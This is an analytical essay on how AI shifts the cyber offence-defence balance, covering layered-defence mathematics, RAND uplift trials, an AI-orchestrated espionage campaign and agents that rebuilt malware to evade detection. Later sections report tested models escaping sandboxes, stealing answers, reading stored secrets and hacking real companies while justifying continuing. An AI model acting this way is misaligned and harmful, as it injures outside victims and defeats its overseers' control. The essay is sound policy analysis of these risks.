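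AI also makes defence harder by producing more software to protect. If a few AI systems write much of the world's code, they may repeat the same mistakes in many places. Organisations may also replace employees with AI agents that attackers can manipulate remotely, and remove the manual controls that would have let people take over after an attack. Even if AI improves a utility's settings, these changes could make its plant more fragile.

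Lohn gives no single answer, partly because "advantage" can mean several things, including lower costs, more damage, greater power to coerce or a stronger temptation to start a war. AI could move these in different directions. The answer also depends on who is attacking whom, how far AI advances and who has access to it. He considers it more useful to ask how technology and policy could push the balance towards defence.

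This is a reasonable position, but the list doesn't weight its 44 effects, and Lohn called the individual assessments preliminary. Readers can use the list to check whether an argument has missed an effect, but not to decide which effects matter most. Two of the arguments he collected can be quantified. One is that defenders benefit because an attacker must get past every defence, and the other is that attackers benefit because they can keep trying and need to succeed only once.

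### The mathematics of layered defence

Organisations usually use several layers of defence, an approach security specialists call defence in depth. An intruder may have to get a message past a filter, run code without triggering antivirus software, obtain an administrator's password and copy files without setting off an alarm. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026), first released in April 2025 and revised in May 2026, examines whether this approach can withstand a very large number of AI attackers. Earlier automated attacks were large but repetitive, so if a worm failed against a target once, a thousand copies would usually fail too. Lohn considers attackers creative enough to make each attempt different.

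Let p be the probability that an attempt gets past any one defence, n the number of defences and N the number of attempts. If the defences are independent, an attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n and fails with probability 1 − p^n. If the attempts are independent too, all N fail with probability (1 − p^n)^N. The probability L that at least one succeeds is therefore

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

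Suppose there are three defences and each stops nine attempts in ten, so that p is 0.1. A single attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, but a thousand attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Doubling the defences to six brings that chance down to 0.1 percent.

When L and p^n are both small, the formula simplifies to N ≈ L / p^n, which is the paper's central result. Each added defence multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by 1/p, so defenders can offset exponential growth in attacks by adding defences at a steady rate, even if each one is weak. Ten defences that each fail 43 percent of the time keep the risk from five attempts at 0.1 percent, and about 25 would do the same for a million attempts.

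Lohn gets a similar result for defences that only slow intruders down while defenders look for them. The number of defences needed then depends on the defenders' rate of detection multiplied by the time each defence takes to overcome. If that product is 1, about twenty defences keep the risk at 0.1 percent against a million attempts. If attackers speed up twice as much as defenders, the product halves and the number of defences has to double. Defenders have some control over attackers' speed, because they can lock accounts after wrong guesses or require human approval for large file transfers. Attackers also often choose to move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

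It is hard in practice to find 25 defences that people will tolerate. Lohn acknowledges that each one adds expense or gets in the way of work. Some systems also have few places to put them. A public website that gives customers direct access to their records may have only one or two barriers between a stranger and every customer's data.

### Shared flaws and attackers that learn

The formula's result also depends heavily on the layers failing independently. Suppose one attempt in ten thousand gets through every layer, for example by using a stolen administrator password that works everywhere. A thousand attempts would then have about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, however many layers the defender added. AI could make such failures more common if one model wrote the software, chose the settings and watched for intruders. Lohn's review raises this risk, though it adds that developers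 could instruct AI systems to vary their designs.

The formula also assumes that attackers don't learn. If an attempt gets past five defences and fails at the sixth, the next one starts again from the beginning. A real intruder may remember how he got past the first five. In the extreme case, each defence stops him only once, so he needs just 2n attempts, or twelve for six defences.

In a less extreme version, the attacker needs many tries to break a defence for the first time but can then pass it every time. If there are n defences and each try at a new one succeeds with probability p, the attacker fails n(1 − p)/p times on average before passing them all. With six defences and p at 0.1, that is 54 failures, whereas an attacker who had to pass all six in a single attempt would need about a million attempts on average. Learning therefore removes the exponential protection that multiple defences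 provide, and defenders have to catch the attacker during the failed attempts.

Lohn finds that detection restores much of the protection. He assumes that defenders have some chance of noticing each attempt, and that when they do, they remove the attacker and repair everything the attacker has broken. With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break and a 5 percent chance of detection per attempt, he calculates that 100,000 attackers together would have less than a 5 percent chance of causing a single breach.

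That figure is much too low, because the calculation gives every attacker the average number of failed attempts, 285. Some of the 100,000 attackers will be lucky and break through far sooner, and only one has to succeed. Under the same assumptions, an attacker has about a 51 percent chance of breaking any one defence before a failed attempt is detected, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of breaking all fifteen. Four or five of the 100,000 would likely succeed, so the probability of at least one breach is about 99 percent. Adding defences still works, since each one roughly halves an attacker's chances, but bringing the probability of a breach below 5 percent would take 22 defences, about half as many again as the example suggests.

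Lohn also assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, because defenders might overhear. This is plausible for rival criminal groups but less so for thousands of copies of one AI agent run by a single operator. The model also leaves out an advantage defenders have, which is that a repair made after one attack can stop others.

Lohn sounded more worried in a December 2025 op-ed for *The National Interest*, written after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model for espionage. According to CSET's summary of the piece, *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he argued that the deeper threat was that core protections such as defence in depth break down against adaptive, large-scale attackers.

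The op-ed and the paper are consistent. The mathematics shows that layered defence can hold if defenders add independent layers, detect intruders and repair the damage. It also shows that an unchanging defence will eventually fail as attempts multiply, and much sooner if attackers learn. Most organisations are closer to the second situation. Still, the paper is more reassuring than the op-ed, and its May 2026 version keeps the hopeful conclusion that small increases in defence may be enough.

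### Computing costs

Adding and monitoring defences costs money, and the CNAS researcher Caleb Withers thinks AI may make this harder to afford. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), he accepts that AI had so far helped defenders on balance. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run once it exists, so a defender can use it everywhere. But the most capable AI models cost money every time they run, and they do better when they run for longer. A defender has to pay to run them across an entire network, while an attacker can concentrate on one promising part. Prices for a given level of ability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but developers kept releasing their newest models at tens of dollars per million tokens (about 750,000 words).

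The strength of this argument depends on what the defender is protecting. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and benefits everyone who installs the resulting fixes, so defenders can share the expense in a way that attackers usually cannot. But nobody else will pay to search a hospital's own network settings or a bank's private code. At $20,000 each, an organisation with 500 such systems would need $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could start with one.

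In his review, Lohn argues that defenders have an advantage in computing. Inside their own network, they can run large models on powerful machines and feed them as much data as they like. An intruder has to use the victim's computers or send data out to his own, and either may give him away. This matters for another of Withers's concerns, that AI could automate the whole kill chain and remove the need for a command and control channel. Stuxnet, which sabotaged an Iranian nuclear facility cut off from the internet, needed years of intelligence work because its makers had to program its actions in advance. An adaptable agent could decide on the spot, but only if a sufficiently capable model could run unnoticed on the victim's machines. Smaller, more efficient models would therefore help attackers in a way that larger ones would not.

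Withers also argues that unreliable AI hurts defenders more, because they have to keep systems running, whereas many attackers can tolerate failures and collateral damage. He writes only that AI "may" favour attackers. He gives that possibility more space than the opposite one because of its consequences, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger.

### The shortage of experts

Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy (ChinaTalk, *Mythos and National Power*), is more definite. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), a paper for RAND, he argues that AI agents will significantly expand the strategic potential of cyber operations, mainly by relieving a shortage of experts. He says cyber weapons have had mostly tactical uses, despite decades of predictions that they would decide conflicts, because attackers could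 not confidently predict the effects of their operations, secrecy rules got in their way, and they could not assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale.

Cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Withers points out that sophisticated operations can take months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour, so they are hard to have ready when a military commander wants them. In Lohn's notation, making expertise easier to obtain would raise N, the number of attempts, and might also raise p if the attempts were better. But defenders are short of experts too, and the same AI could help them add layers of defence. Sulmeyer's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what governments will be able to attempt than about who will win.

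More labour would also help less with prediction. A government that can launch a hundred different attacks can be more confident that one will succeed, as Lohn notes, but it also runs a greater risk of hitting unintended targets. His other explanation for the modest record of cyber weapons is that the major powers wanted to avoid escalation while these weapons were developing. If restraint mattered more than the shortage of experts, AI would change little until a government decided to stop holding back.

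## RAND's experiments and the test for full autonomy

Sulmeyer's argument about expert labour assumes that AI can do specialist work for non-specialists. RAND tested this for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The first experiment found little clear benefit from AI. A re-test with newer models, published a month later, produced very different results.

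### A trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Only half of the 157 participants could use AI models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants worked on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a person or an AI system must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden data, called the flag. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, each meant to represent a complete operation.

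On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical skills. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. AI's estimated effects on completion rates were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

That is different from showing that AI didn't help. Even if half the participants were novices and all of them attempted the easiest chain, only about 40 would have been on each side of the comparison. The margin of error could then be as large as 22 points, so an 18-point gain would be compatible with no effect or a very large one. Results on the harder chains could be even less informative, because counting completed attacks misses any improvement that falls short of a completed attack.

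Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally with every task. Novices who finished a challenge also did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not significant either, and they are harder to interpret because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices to finish, those who finished with AI would no longer have had similar skills to those who finished without it.

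The models' safeguards also slowed some participants. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those, or about one AI user in five, needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker using a model without safeguards would not lose this time.

### The same challenges with agents

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total model fees. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge in their prompts and intervened only minimally, to work around processes that had stopped responding.

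The re-test used newer models than the trial and ran them as agents instead of chatbots. A novice with a chatbot has to understand its advice, carry it out and explain what went wrong, whereas an agent runs the commands itself, reads the results and tries again. Because RAND changed both at once, the re-test can't show how much each change contributed.

Other evidence suggests that both matter. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article by researchers at IAPS, cites tests by the security firm Irregular in which leading models scored near zero on expert-level attack challenges until mid-2025 but succeeded 60 percent of the time by late autumn. RAND's participants used models available in August, so the trial didn't capture most of that improvement.

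UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models ran on two practice networks, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computation a model used improved its performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. This favours an agent that keeps working for an hour over a chatbot that answers occasional questions.

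The re-test had no human participants, so it did not measure uplift as the trial had. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. The simple prompts make that inference reasonable, but RAND's own researchers typed them. In at least one run, a model also saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had already made on the target. RAND takes this as a warning that an organisation that only partly repairs the damage from one intrusion may make the next one cheaper.

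RAND now wants tests with active defenders who can detect an attack and respond to it. The targets in capture-the-flag challenges are vulnerable and passive, and once AI solves every challenge, the scores can no longer show progress. These challenges also leave out detection, which provides much of the protection in Lohn's model of layered defence. An agent that makes a hundred noisy attempts in an hour may do very well against a passive target but quickly lose access to a guarded one. Tests with defenders cost more, however, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are, so comparing models will become harder.

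### Where analysts draw the line

Analysts disagree about what an AI must do, beyond solving a challenge without help, to carry out an autonomous intrusion. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, sets the lowest bar. Its *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) declares that autonomous offensive cyber "has arrived" because a leading model can independently execute the full kill chain against a real network. Booz Allen also urges the United States to build up its cyber capabilities, and the firm could win contracts for that work.

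RAND's policy work puts more emphasis on planning. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) want governments to prepare for AI systems that can both plan and execute offensive operations. An agent that only carries out a human's plan would not fit this description. They consider it unknown exactly what these systems will be able to do and when, and offer questions to guide decisions in areas ranging from diplomacy to law enforcement.

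The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) sets the strictest standard. Its researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks to months without continuous human oversight. They write in Just Security that such a system would have to be able to run, at minimum, an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. They chose this level because it separates opportunistic attacks from campaigns with strategic effects. Their example is the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and copied the security clearance files of millions of people. They think AI could reach this level before the end of the decade, though they acknowledge that extrapolating from current trends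 has limits.

The word "continuous" is open to interpretation, since a supervisor who approves one decision a day is not overseeing an attack continuously. But the IAPS researchers also distinguish systems that assist an operator from those that plan and execute operations from start to finish. A system that must wait for approval at each major step does not belong to the second group. CSET's command and control test would not identify such a system, because the channel may stay open whether or not the system needs approval.

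### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

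People chose the targets and approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go further, and the final selection of data to take. The AI did most of the work in between. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the pace, number and pattern of requests. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported scepticism about the figure. The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had released no hard technical data that would let others investigate. The criticism is fair, but even a precise figure would be of little use for judging autonomy, because it measures how much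 of the work AI did, and the few minutes of human work included the decisions about whether to attack and what to steal.

It is uncertain how well the victims had protected themselves. IAPS described the targets as well defended, but also wrote that the AI exploited existing gaps, such as unpatched systems or default passwords. Both can be true, since a large company with good security may still have one neglected server. In that case, the campaign is weak evidence that AI can defeat strong defences. Anthropic did not name the victims, and IAPS considered the operation's impact unknown.

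According to Anthropic, the AI also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign therefore does not meet the IAPS standard, and it does not fit Hodgson and colleagues' description if "plan" includes choosing the target. The Just Security article calls it the first known large campaign that an AI system primarily planned and executed, which understates the human operators' role in the planning. The article later describes the campaign more accurately as an early experiment.

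Attackers have since handed more of the work to AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malicious code and, if they did, to rebuild the code until it went undetected. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. In another case, a criminal group took login tokens belonging to more than 40 corporate customers of a software provider in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

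The Russian case provides some of the evidence that RAND's challenges could not, because the agents were responding to real defensive products. But the agents were not facing people trying to remove them from a network. Anthropic also reports that humans still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. None of these cyber operations used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so the operations are a poor guide to what the strongest systems could do.

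### Models that attacked real companies during tests

Nobody ordered the attacks that had the least human direction. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) explains that OpenAI had given two models difficult security problems to measure their abilities. The models tried to get a high score by stealing the answers, and took thousands of actions over several days.

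Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials from a security monitoring tool.

OpenAI's researchers set the problems, but the models chose the target and made the operational decisions, so in that respect the attack was more autonomous than the espionage campaign. The models also had to find a previously unknown vulnerability to leave the test environment, so at least one of the barriers was not trivial. The strength of Hugging Face's own defences is less clear. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some details in late August, when it and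 two independent research firms published their findings. The attack meets the less demanding tests for autonomy, but it lasted only days, and IAPS requires weeks or months.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, and a fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. All four took place during capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag. There were seven runs in all, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

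| Model | How it reached a real target | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It could not abort its task | It broke into outside systems |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company shared a name with the fictional target | It identified the company as real but continued, copying user data and deleting records |
| Mythos 5 | It published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed | It used one victim's credentials to enter a security company's database |
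| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one | It compromised one company, then stopped after concluding that the target was real |

People chose the fictional targets, and the models reached the real ones through mistaken identity, broad searching or chance. Mythos 5 had not identified the security company before the company's own scanner installed the software. No human made the decisions during the attacks, but only because nobody knew the attacks were happening. The models carried out the attacks autonomously but did very little of the planning that Hodgson and colleagues or IAPS have in mind.

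The victims in the first three incidents were also poorly protected. Anthropic reported that the models used basic techniques against weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. The exception was the public repository where Mythos 5 published its software, which automatically removed the package after about an hour.

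It is harder to establish whether the models took the systems to be real. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test arrangements, because the models had usually described the real systems as simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points within the original attack with different evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards justifying whatever would complete the task.

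The same method weakened the most reassuring result from July, in which the research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. In most reruns, it continued the attack. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, taking a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. But the newer models always described the setting as simulated before acting, and this time they were right, so the result may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic found no single root cause and gave the independent evaluation group METR wide access for its own investigation.

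In UK AISI's test of Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, so a configuration error cannot explain the incident. Axios reports that Meta has also acknowledged a model hacking real systems during testing. Cases at four organisations are difficult to blame on one careless laboratory or one unusual model.

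### Oversight inside AI companies

Helen Toner, CSET's executive director and a former OpenAI board member, called the Hugging Face breach the first known cyberattack that AI "conceived, designed, and executed". Two days after her article appeared, Anthropic disclosed incidents that had begun in April, and it later found the January incident. Whether the breach was still the first depends on how "conceived" is interpreted, since Anthropic had told its models to carry out an attack, though not on the companies they ended up attacking.

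Toner is more concerned with what the breach revealed about regulation. US policy had begun to focus on testing models before their public release, but companies use their most advanced systems internally long before then, and outsiders can be harmed in the meantime. The public learned of the breach only because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it. According to Toner, no existing policy for managing the risks of advanced models would have required them to tell even the government.

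She proposes that companies regularly run the usual pre-release tests on their best internal models, perhaps every quarter. In the longer term, governments could borrow from other industries. Bank regulators place permanent teams of examiners inside large banks, biological laboratories must meet protection standards that depend on the material they handle, and companies in several industries must report incidents.

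She proposes more testing, but these attacks happened during tests. Quarterly testing would create more chances for the same kind of accident unless the test environments also became more secure, so something like the laboratory standards may need to come first. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was already public, so rules limited to unreleased systems would cover only part of the problem.

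The case for mandatory reporting is stronger, because victims cannot always detect an intrusion themselves. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it only when Anthropic told them. But a duty to report helps only if companies also look for incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the January intrusion, which the company did not find until August.
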